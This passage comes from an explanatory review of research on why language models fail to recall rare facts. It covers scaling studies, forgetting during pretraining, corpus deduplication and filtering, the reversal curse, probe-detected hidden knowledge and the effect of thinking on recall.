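The curve has three parts. At the bottom, models fill in a template. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model produced 215 references, of which the service could verify 22. Eight of its nine political science references cited the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971), with different years. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters used 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics.

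In the middle, quality rises with both model size and the number of works, and many references are real papers with wrong details. The service fully verified 30% of the references from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, 63% at 70 billion and 72% at 405 billion. Gains level off at the top, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 scored between 0.76 and 0.81. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.85, so the largest models may not have reached the limit.

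Larger models also recalled less famous papers. Smith and colleagues looked up the citation count of each correctly recalled paper. The median was 2,419 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and 806 and 589 for the two versions with 405 billion parameters. Across ten models, a tenfold increase in size cut the median by a little more than half. This supports the idea that a larger model's extra knowledge concerns rarer facts, and the evidence doesn't depend on the count of works per topic.

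#### How far size could go

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters, and probably more, to score 0.90 on the second topic. The rounded coefficients in the formula above give about 33 trillion. Lowering the coefficient for size from 1.48 to 1.42, which is within its margin of error, gives 52 trillion, so the estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

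The contrast between the two topics also has weaknesses. Each score comes from about ten references. Across all 24 topics, DeepSeek V4 Pro's quality was almost unrelated to the number of works on a topic (a rank correlation of 0.02, against a median of 0.55 for all models). Smith and colleagues attribute this to the model's high scores on nearly every topic. Ten references also make up nearly a third of the works on rural dropout but a tiny share of those on climate change, so the rare topic is harder partly because it has fewer correct answers.

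One of the five authors, Matthew Smith, co-founded SourceVerify and so has a financial interest in it. The other four checked it against human reviewers, and the published agreement figures exclude Smith's own ratings. SourceVerify agreed with the reviewers on 94.4% of 301 ratings. In all 17 disagreements it failed to confirm a real paper, and it never accepted an invented one, so its errors would lower the scores.

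### Questions sorted by difficulty

Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* measured the effect of size across a wider range of facts. Li tested 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 1,300 questions, after removing those with ambiguous names or labels. The average share of correct answers over the seven tiers rose by 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, and size accounted for 91% of the variation between models.

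This average combines very different gains:

| Tier | Smallest landmark model that answers correctly | Gain per tenfold increase in size (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 billion parameters | 7.2 |
| 2 | 7.6 billion | 14.4 |
| 3 | 32 billion | 27.5 |
| 4 | 235 billion | 29.7 |
| 5 | 1 trillion | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | 7.7 |
| 7 | None | 2.2 |

Almost every model can answer the questions in the first tier, and hardly any open model is large enough to answer those in the last two. In the tiers between, accuracy rises steeply with model size. Part of this pattern is built into the test, because Li sorted the questions by which landmark models answered them, but the 88 of 93 models that played no part in the sorting follow the same line. The average gain also depends on having equal numbers of questions in each tier, and a test made up mostly of very obscure facts would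 show smaller gains.

#### New models of the same size

Small models have improved quickly at reasoning. At a fixed size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, rose by about 2 points a month. Li checked whether factual knowledge had also improved, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, their factual knowledge score rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. It would have risen by about 1.3 points a month if models had become more efficient at storing facts as quickly as they had at other tasks.

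Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) independently reran the analysis in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, using an earlier version of the data and adjusting for developer and model family. They again found no meaningful gain over time. A new small model may therefore match an old large one at reasoning and still know far fewer obscure facts.

#### Total and active parameters

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which divide many of their weights into groups, called experts, and use only a few groups for each token. For 41 such models, the total number of parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in Li's scores, and the number active at one time accounted for 41%. This fits the idea that facts are spread over all the experts. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that the comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters,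 and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. When they compared how well each count predicts a model's size, active parameters did only about 13% worse.

In a controlled experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts that used 8.8% of its parameters at a time. An ordinary model with the same total number of parameters stored only 1.3 times as many facts.

#### Refusals and the size of closed models

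Li's score gives no credit for "I don't know", so it underestimates models that often decline to answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, but the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%. On the fifth tier, the older model refused 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%. Most of the drop probably comes from the newer model refusing more often, although the test can't show how many of the refused questions it could have answered. Letting a model think before answering raised scores by an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs, which suggests that models store some facts they can recall only after thinking.

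Li also reversed the calculation to estimate the size of closed models from their scores, but these estimates are rough. Li first put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC found that the code replaced negative tier scores with zero, although the paper said it did not, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied with ten estimates under different scoring choices, ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and accepted that the method could not reliably give the size of closed models. The revised paper gives a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, and even this range assumes that size and knowledge are related in GPT-5.5 as they are in open models.

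### How the 2023 forecast has fared

Later work supports the general point of Kandpal and colleagues' forecast. Accuracy on rare facts still rises with the logarithm of model size, so each further gain requires several times as many parameters. But their figure of 10^18 parameters looks much too high. Smith and colleagues' estimate for a topic with 32 works is about 20,000 times smaller. GPT-5.5 also answered 67% of the questions in Li's sixth tier, where a model with a trillion parameters had got every question wrong, and nothing suggests that GPT-5.5 has close to a quadrillion parameters.

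A likely reason is that the estimate extends a straight line through the BLOOM models' scores. Both Li and Smith and colleagues describe accuracy on a given set of facts as an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first and then more steeply. If the BLOOM models were still on the lower part of that curve, the line would overstate the size needed. Neither study repeated the original test, though. The questions differ, and a quality of 0.90 on a list of references is a different target from human accuracy on Natural Questions.

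### Facts that stand out

Recall varies with how distinctive a fact is, as well as with model size and the fact's frequency. Li found that models recognised 22.6% of researchers with common East Asian surnames but 44.6% of those with unusual names, after allowing for citations. Models also recall some facts about a thing better than others. For prominent places and institutions, they gave the correct name 73% of the time and the correct founding year 47% of the time. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Many texts that mention a famous bridge repeat its name, but few give the year it opened.

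Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, built a predictor that takes distinctiveness into account, which they call Size-dependent Mutual Information. They calculated it as follows:

1. Find the share of documents in the corpus that mention the subject, P(s), the answer, P(o), and both, P(s,o).
2. Calculate I = P(s,o) × log₂[P(s,o) / (P(s) × P(o))]. The ratio compares how often the two appear together with how often they would do so by chance.
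3. Take the logarithm of I and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. Call the result MI.
4. Raise MI to the power 1 + 1/log₂ Φ, where Φ is the number of parameters.

If a subject and an answer each appear in 10% of documents, and always together, I is 0.33. If they still appear together in 10% of documents, but the subject appears in 20% and the answer in 40%, I falls to 0.03, because the subject is then much less useful for predicting the answer, even though the pair is just as frequent.

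Jiang and colleagues tested the predictor on 12,671 facts and 24 models whose training corpora they could search. They grouped facts with similar values and compared each group's average accuracy with the prediction. For Pythia, an open model with 12 billion parameters, the number of shared documents explained 60% of the variation between groups, and the new measure explained 86%. For the rarest fifth of the facts, the number of shared documents explained only 5%, while the new measure, which reflects the link between subject and answer, explained 76%.

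Some of the individual cases are less convincing. The sports club Csepel SC appears in only 398 passages of the corpus, but 172 of them also mention Budapest, and the model placed the club's headquarters there 66% of the time. It gave "Europe" as the location of Paris only 4% of the time, although the two appear together in 3.8 million passages. Jiang and colleagues note that the model is more likely to answer "France". That answer is also correct, so the low score partly reflects how answers were scored.

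Model size adds almost nothing to the predictor. Step 4 raised R² by only 0.003 to 0.004 on average. If MI is 0.3, going from 14 million to 176 billion parameters changes the result from 0.285 to 0.290. Jiang and colleagues also fitted a separate line for each model, so the slopes of those lines, rather than the measure, capture most of the effect of size. Their results are good evidence that distinctiveness matters but don't show how it combines with size.

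Predictions are also much less accurate for single facts than for groups of facts. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the predicted accuracy for a fact was typically off by about 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.30 when predicting from the plain count.

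## Why training fails to keep rare facts

Large models have room for far more facts than they retain, according to estimates of how much each parameter can store. Much of the shortfall arises during training. When a fact appears in the training text, the update makes the right answer slightly more probable. Later updates on unrelated text gradually undo that gain. If the fact returns soon enough, the next gain adds to what remains of the last one, and after enough repetitions the model can state the fact. Otherwise, each exposure starts again from almost nothing.

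### Gains that fade

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured this process in real training runs. They resumed pretraining OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters from saved checkpoints, and mixed in passages about invented things, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times in identical wording, 100 steps apart. A step is one update of the weights, here based on a batch of about 4 million tokens. Other passages appeared ten times in different wordings, and a third group appeared once. Ordinary training then continued for 1,500 steps. Throughout, the researchers tracked the probability the model gave to the closing words of test sentences about each passage.

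The probability jumped after each exposure and then sank. After the last exposure, the remaining share of the gain fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. For the 7-billion-parameter model, partway through pretraining and with identical passages, that share fell by about 25 percentage points with each tenfold increase in steps. According to the fitted line, about 60% of the gain remains after 100 steps, 35% after 1,000 and none after roughly 25,000 steps, or 105 billion tokens.

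Chang and colleagues infer that a model never learns a fact, however long training lasts, if the fact's appearances are further apart than a "learnability threshold". If the threshold is 105 billion tokens, a corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens would have to state a fact about 14 times for the model to learn it. This fits the retraining experiment of Kandpal and colleagues, in which deleting the few documents behind a rare fact hardly changed accuracy. But the 105 billion figure is rough, because it comes from extending a line about sixteen times beyond the measured period, and estimates for other checkpoints and wordings run from about 70 billion to more than 1 trillion tokens. Chang and colleagues also expect the threshold to differ between facts, and they measured probabilities without checking what the model would answer.

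Smaller batches made forgetting much faster per token. With 128 sequences per batch instead of 2,048, the gain would have vanished after about 3 billion tokens. Most of this difference comes from the smaller batches giving 16 times as many updates on the same text. The point at which the gain vanishes fell only from about 25,000 updates to about 11,000.

The larger model gained more from each exposure to a fact than the smaller one. But a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one trained on 170 billion. More training text therefore seems to help mainly by repeating more facts more often.

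Frequency is not the only factor in whether a model keeps a fact. Gottesman and colleagues found that facts of similar frequency could fare differently, and suggest that when a fact first appears in training also matters. Christoph and colleagues note that a model can answer a question correctly at one point in training and wrongly later. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports that when finished models were trained further on documents about particular entities, their knowledge of frequent entities improved briefly and then declined. Their knowledge of rare entities barely improved, and they never learned some of them.

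### Learning about invented people

Natural text mixes facts with everything else a model has to learn. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) isolated the facts by training small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, as Allen-Zhu and Li had done. They tested each person's attributes in sentence forms the model had not seen for that person, so it could not answer by reciting a biography.

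The model first learned how common each attribute value was. Its performance then stalled at a level it could reach without knowing anything about any individual. It started to link names to attributes only after this plateau. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, so the model began learning these links later when each person appeared less often.

During the plateau, the model's attention layers, which move information between words, gradually learned to carry a person's name to the position where the model predicts the attribute. To test whether this caused the delay, Zucchet and colleagues restarted training with attention patterns copied from a model that had already passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared. They conclude that the final model retains nothing from the data it trained on before the plateau ended. If the same holds in ordinary pretraining,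 a model will not retain a rare fact whose few mentions all come early in training.

When some people appeared much more often than others, the plateau was shorter, because the model could build its lookup mechanism on the frequent ones. It was shortest when frequency fell with an exponent of 0.6 to 0.8, somewhat less steeply than in Zipf's law. After the plateau, however, the rarest people limited how much the model learned in total, and equal frequencies worked best. Training on a subset of people first and then on everyone equally gave the best results overall.

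Models can also learn a shortcut from uneven frequencies. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, small models asked which of two countries is larger began by choosing the more frequent name. When all names were equally frequent, the models skipped this phase and learned the task faster.

When Zucchet and colleagues trained a finished model on biographies of new people, its accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing the original biographies back in recovered some of the lost accuracy but did not prevent the initial drop. Training on only a subset of the original people caused no such collapse, which suggests that the new facts cause the damage, rather than neglect of the old ones. The attention patterns barely changed, so Zucchet and colleagues place the damage in the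 feed-forward layers, where the model stores associations between names and attributes.

How much a model forgets also depends on its spare capacity. Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, nearly eliminated forgetting by having a model generate text and then penalising changes in its predictions on that text. The method failed in models close to capacity, which could learn new information only by overwriting old information.

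### Why smaller models lose more

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how model size affects forgetting. It studies tasks such as comparing two numbers rather than single facts, so applying its results to rare facts is an inference.

#### The argument from scaling

Their starting point is a known regularity in training. A model's loss, the penalty for predicting the next word badly, falls with the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D roughly as

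L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L₀ is the loss that no model can remove, A and B are constants, α is about 0.46 and β about 0.51. With unlimited text the last term disappears, but A/N^α remains. However much text a small model trains on, its loss stops there, and a larger model may get below that level with a limited amount of text.

The formula also shows how much larger the second model must be. Suppose the computing budget is proportional to N × D, and developers divide it between size and text to minimize the loss. The text term is then about 0.9 times the size term, so the larger model's loss is about 1.9 × A/N^α above L₀. That is lower than the small model's limit once the larger model has about four times as many parameters. Huang and colleagues use a separate exponent of 0.34 for the loss of optimally trained models. With that exponent, the required ratio depends on the constants, but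 a large enough model still overtakes any given small one.

They call this argument phenomenological because power laws may not hold for unlimited data. It also does not show which part of the text only the larger model learns.

#### Competition for neurons

To find out, they built an artificial mixture of 32 tasks, some far more frequent than others. In each task, a network predicts an output from a long list of random numbers, and the output depends strongly on some features of the list and weakly on others. The network first compresses the list into N numbers, where N is its width, so it can keep only N features for all the tasks together. Huang and colleagues proved that the best network keeps the N features with the highest utility:

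utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

Suppose a common task supplies 95% of the examples and a rare task 5%, and the features of each task have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. A feature's utility is its strength times its task's share of the examples, so the common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare task's best feature has 0.05. A network of width four learns the common task's first four features and nothing about the rare task, even though the fourth feature adds little. A network of width five also learns the rare task's best feature.

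Trained networks followed this rule closely. Networks too narrow for a rare task did not learn it even after a million steps, ten times the usual number, although they could have learned it if trained on that task alone. Frequency alone did not determine the order, because a common but complicated task has weak features that can rank below the main feature of a rarer, simpler task.

The rule describes where training ends, and a second analysis explains how common tasks undo the learning of a rare one during training. When two tasks share a single neuron, an example of the rare task turns it slightly towards that task. Each example of the common task then turns it back, leaving a fraction 1 − 2η of the turn, where η is the size of an update. If η is 0.01, 100 common examples leave only 13% of the turn. With two neurons, one can settle on each task. A wide network also fits the common tasks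 so well that they produce only small errors and therefore small updates, which do little harm to the other tasks.

Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplying the missing examples in one batch, so that the task's overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks gained a little from each batch and lost it before the next, while wide networks kept part of the gain and built on it. Longer gaps hurt networks of every width, but hurt narrow ones far more. The single-neuron example explains why rare gains fade, but it predicts an exponential loss, faster than the logarithmic decline Chang and colleagues measured in language models.

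#### Planted tasks in language models

The same team then pretrained five OLMo models, with roughly 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of the Dolma corpus and mixed examples of two invented tasks into the text. They picked 100 random tokens and assigned each a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, a third token shows whether the first value is smaller than the second, so "address analyze pony" means that "address" has a smaller value than "analyze". In the addition task, the third token's value is the sum of the first two, starting again from 0 after 99. The team trained the models on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and tested them on the other half, so a model could answer the test pairs only by working out the underlying order or arithmetic. The frequency of the added examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

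Larger models learned the tasks from less frequent examples. Huang and colleagues also compared models at the point where they predicted ordinary text equally well. When a batch held roughly 10 to 100 examples of the comparison task, models of all sizes did about equally well on it. At about one example per batch, the smaller models stalled one after another while the larger ones kept improving. Models also learned the task less well when the same number of examples came in widely spaced bursts.

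They also measured gradient interference, or how closely updates from ordinary text align with the task's own updates in the neurons that handle the task. The similarity, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction, was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and almost exactly 0 (± 0.02) in the 1-billion-parameter model. In the small model, ordinary text kept disturbing the neurons the task depended on.

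Raising a task's frequency had much the same effect as enlarging the model. A 1-billion-parameter model formed the internal features for a task sooner when examples of it were more frequent. On the addition task, only larger models trained at higher frequencies went from memorising the training pairs to answering new ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that repeating target material may be cheaper than training a larger model, though they did not compare the costs. Repeating some material also reduces everything else's share of the training data.

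#### From tasks to facts

This account plausibly extends to facts, because learning a planted task and learning a fact both depend on an early gain lasting until the next exposure, and Chang and colleagues observed such gains fading for individual facts. But the thousands of examples of a planted task share one rule, so what the model learns from each can add up to a general solution, whereas a fact such as a museum's founding year follows no rule. Even the rarest planted task also appeared about 5,000 times in a full run of 50,000 steps, while a typical rare fact appears fewer than 100 times. The account therefore applies best to facts that recur occasionally, because a fact that appears only once has no second exposure to build on, whatever the model's size.

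Huang and colleagues do not claim that interference is the complete explanation. Larger models can also represent more and may learn more from each example. The team did not test language models with more than 4 billion parameters.

### One wording or many

A fact that few documents state usually comes in few wordings, which makes it harder to draw out. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this in an earlier paper of the series that measured storage capacity. They trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then trained them further on questions and answers about half of these people and asked about the other half. The share of correct answers depended on how the training text varied:

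| Biographies of each person in training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, each in the fixed order | 41% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

More repetition did not make up for the lack of variety. A model with 682 million parameters, trained on each person's single biography 1,350 times, could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered hardly any questions about people who were not in its question training.

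The cause was how the models had stored the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict a person's attributes from a model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only 2% of the time until the word before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had in effect learned that someone with a particular birth date, birthplace and degree works at a particular company. A question that gives only the name supplies none of those cues. When the model had been trained on five varied biographies per person, a classifier could identify the employer as soon as the name had appeared.

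Training on text about well-documented people can improve a model's recall of facts about obscure ones. When Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each to the training data, accuracy on people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about those people had not changed. The added text had to be similar to the existing biographies, and a general collection of encyclopedia articles and books did not produce the gain. Recall of real obscure people may improve less if the texts about them look nothing like biographies of famous people.

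Training on varied statements of a fact is not always enough for a model to retrieve it. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), models trained only on plain statements never produced the fact when the request took the form of a list. When 5% of the facts, none of them in the test, also appeared in request forms, accuracy on the test facts rose to 38%, and at 20% it reached 74%. With paraphrased statements instead of request forms, accuracy was 0.3%. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had the advantage of also being trained on questions about other people.

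Varied training examples also help a model keep old facts as it learns new ones. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model facts one after another. With varied examples, only three facts could no longer be drawn out by questions. Facts taught by repeating a statement did worse, but even those the model could no longer use kept about 69% of their original gain in log-probability. In many failures, the model gave the newest fact instead of the one requested.

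Paraphrasing also has limits. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) found that repeating a text verbatim stopped helping after about 20 exposures and then did harm, and that paraphrasing prevented this harm. But paraphrasing improved factual learning only when models had at least 7 billion parameters and batches were small, and it slightly harmed a model with 1 billion parameters. The paper attributes conflicting earlier results to batch size. Allen-Zhu and Li reported gains from paraphrasing with batches of 96 sequences, while a study with batches of 2,048 reported harm.

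### What cleaning the corpus does to the tail

Before training, developers usually remove near-copies of documents, a step called deduplication. The *FineWeb2* (2025) pipeline, for example, groups highly similar documents and keeps one from each group. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found that this made models reproduce memorised training text ten times less often and in some cases improved their predictions by up to 10%. In FineWeb2, however, the effect on quality differed greatly between languages, with no clear link to how much text each language had.

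Deduplication probably helps most rare facts, because removing copies of popular pages gives pages without copies a larger share of the corpus. Chang and colleagues also found that gains from identical passages usually faded faster than gains from paraphrased ones. But identical copies did raise the probability a model gave to a fact, and some rare facts are repeated only in identical copies. If twenty news sites carry the same press release about a village museum, deduplication reduces twenty exposures to one.

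Filtering, which discards pages that look like spam, errors or poor writing, carries a greater risk for rare facts. In *Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family* (2024), filters removed 97% of documents on average across languages. If a filter kept 3% of documents at random, a fact stated in 100 documents would have a 95% chance of surviving in at least one, a fact stated in ten a 26% chance, and a fact stated in only one a 3% chance. Real filters do not choose at random, and they may favour pages with reliable facts. But they do discard some useful pages, as shown by the questions that Pan and colleagues built from discarded pages.

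Keeping all the text also has a drawback, because worthless text leaves a model less capacity for facts, as Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments showed. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that models trained on an unfiltered crawl of the web outperformed those trained on filtered versions, but only when the model was large enough and the training long enough. The comparison used average loss, which depends mostly on common kinds of text, so the unfiltered pages may have improved the models without teaching them many rare facts.

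## Facts that are stored but cannot be recalled

Allen-Zhu and Li's models could recite biographies of invented people but could not answer questions about them. If large models store real facts the same way, some of their wrong answers about obscure subjects are about facts they have learned. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Nitay Calderon and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion measured how often this happens.

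### Testing storage and recall separately

Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from the opening summaries of Wikipedia pages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the facts and wrote the questions, and the team used web search to discard questions with more than one answer. Each fact links two entities and comes with ten questions:

- Two passage questions give the model the Wikipedia text up to the point where the second entity appears. One has the model continue the text, and the other asks for the missing entity.
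- Four ordinary questions come without the passage. Two ask for the second entity and two, the reverse questions, ask for the first. Each pair has one question worded like Wikipedia and one in everyday language.
- Four multiple-choice questions repeat the ordinary ones with four options each.

Thirteen models answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without, which produced about 4.5 million responses. A model's grade on a question, g, is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect answers together. Two definitions follow:

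- A model **encodes** a fact if g > 0.5 on *at least one* of the two passage questions, without thinking.
- A model **knows** a fact if g > 0.5 on *all four* ordinary questions.

Combining the two definitions, with and without thinking, gives five profiles. The table illustrates them with one fact, that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. The last three columns give the percentage of WikiProfile facts in each profile. Gemma 3 27B is an open Google model with 27 billion parameters.

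| Profile | What the model does with the Oasis fact | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Completes the passage and answers all four questions without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Completes the passage but needs thinking to answer all four questions | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | Completes the passage but misses at least one question even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
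| Inference without encoding | Cannot complete the passage but answers all four questions with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | Cannot complete the passage and misses at least one question even with thinking | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |

In the fourth profile, a model might remember that Oasis came from Manchester and that new bands often played at the Boardwalk, and infer that Oasis probably played there.

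Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, however, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. Model size helped much more with storage than with recall. Between the 1-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%.

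### Rare and popular pages

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones.

Multiplying these figures shows that Gemini 3 Pro recalled about 60% of all the rare facts and 84% of all the popular ones. If it had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, the 60% would have risen only to 63%. On this measure, nearly all of the 24-point gap comes from recall. The recall gap was much larger than the encoding gap in ten of the 13 models. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, which had not encoded many of the rare facts.

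### Questions asked in reverse

The direction of a question affects recall as well as the yes-or-no answers that He and colleagues tested. For *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", each worded 30 ways. When the name came first in training, the model could describe the person 50% of the time, but it never produced the name from the description and gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. When the description came first, the model produced the name from the description 96.7% of the time and the description from the name 0.1% of the time.

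The researchers found a similar pattern in real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. GPT-4 easily reversed statements in its prompt, so it could make the inference. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also traces the problem to word order in training. Models that had seen facts in both orders were almost equally accurate in both directions.

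The effect is smaller in WikiProfile. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when the question was reversed. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the association in both directions and only have trouble producing the answer.

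The multiple-choice result does not establish this, because the options include the answer. When "Oasis" is on the list, a model can use what it learned in the forward direction, that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, even if it has no association from the Boardwalk to Oasis.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that such an association exists by default. The researchers used training methods that have a model fill in hidden words in a sentence, which can overcome the reversal curse. The methods worked only if the hidden words sometimes included the entity that the reverse question asks for. Otherwise, reverse accuracy was 0% on all three datasets where they ran this test. The models also represented a fact and its reverse very differently, so the researchers think the models store them as separate entries. The models were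 small and the facts mostly invented, so the result may not carry over to GPT-5.

WikiProfile's numbers fit the idea of separate entries fairly well. If GPT-5's direct and reverse failures were unrelated, it would know about 61% of its encoded facts in both directions, and the actual figure is about 65%. A rare fact, stated in only a few documents, may appear in only one order. The model would then never have stored it in a form it could use to answer the reverse question.

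### Hidden knowledge

WikiProfile measures what a model has stored by what it writes. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked at the model's internal states instead. For each question, they collected correct and incorrect answers and measured knowledge as the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer got the higher score. External scores use only the model's output probabilities. Their internal score came from a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise correct answers from the model's internal states. Hidden knowledge is the amount by which knowledge measured with the internal score exceeds knowledge measured with the best external score.

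Researchers tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, sampling 1,000 answers to each. A probe of the models' internal states showed 40% more knowledge on average than their outputs did, ranging from 14% more in Llama 3 to 57% more in Gemma 2. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1%. It never produced the full answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts, although the probe ranked that answer first.

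On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had never generated it and the researchers had to add it by hand. Some of these cases may be luck, because a model often produces only a few different wrong answers. If there are five, a classifier that ranked answers at random would still put the correct answer first one time in six.

Hidden knowledge is also hard to use. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the samples.

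### Why thinking helps

Thinking lets a model recall some of these facts without a probe. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, models trained to think recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with fewer than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. For Gemini 3 Pro, thinking raised recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3, which narrowed the gap between them from 21 points to 12.5. Thinking also narrowed GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

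These questions need no chain of deductions, so it isn't obvious why thinking should help. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied models that can answer with thinking on or off, and found two reasons why it does.

The first is extra computation. They replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This filler contains no information, yet accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on simpler questions about entities. A single "Let me think." helped less. On SimpleQA Verified, accuracy rose with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

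The second cause is that recalling related facts makes the right one easier to produce, which the researchers call factual priming. Without thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. The researchers then removed the answer from the list and gave the rest to the model with thinking turned off, and it again answered correctly. When given meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

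Priming can also mislead, because the model may invent the related facts. The researchers used a search-enabled model to check the facts in each stretch of thinking. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of final answers were correct when all the intermediate facts were true, versus 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions could cause both false intermediate facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) also found that thinking recovers some missed answers and overturns some correct ones.

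Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 models in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* and found that longer thinking did not consistently raise closed-book accuracy and often produced more false answers. For the open model gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors on SimpleQA were on questions it had declined to answer when it thought less. These findings are compatible with the WikiProfile results, because Zhao and colleagues mainly compared shorter with longer thinking and note that some thinking can still be better than none.

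Current models may not reason in the way that best helps them recall facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, report that by default, reasoning models do not recall facts as well as they could, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, can improve their recall.

### How far the recall explanation goes

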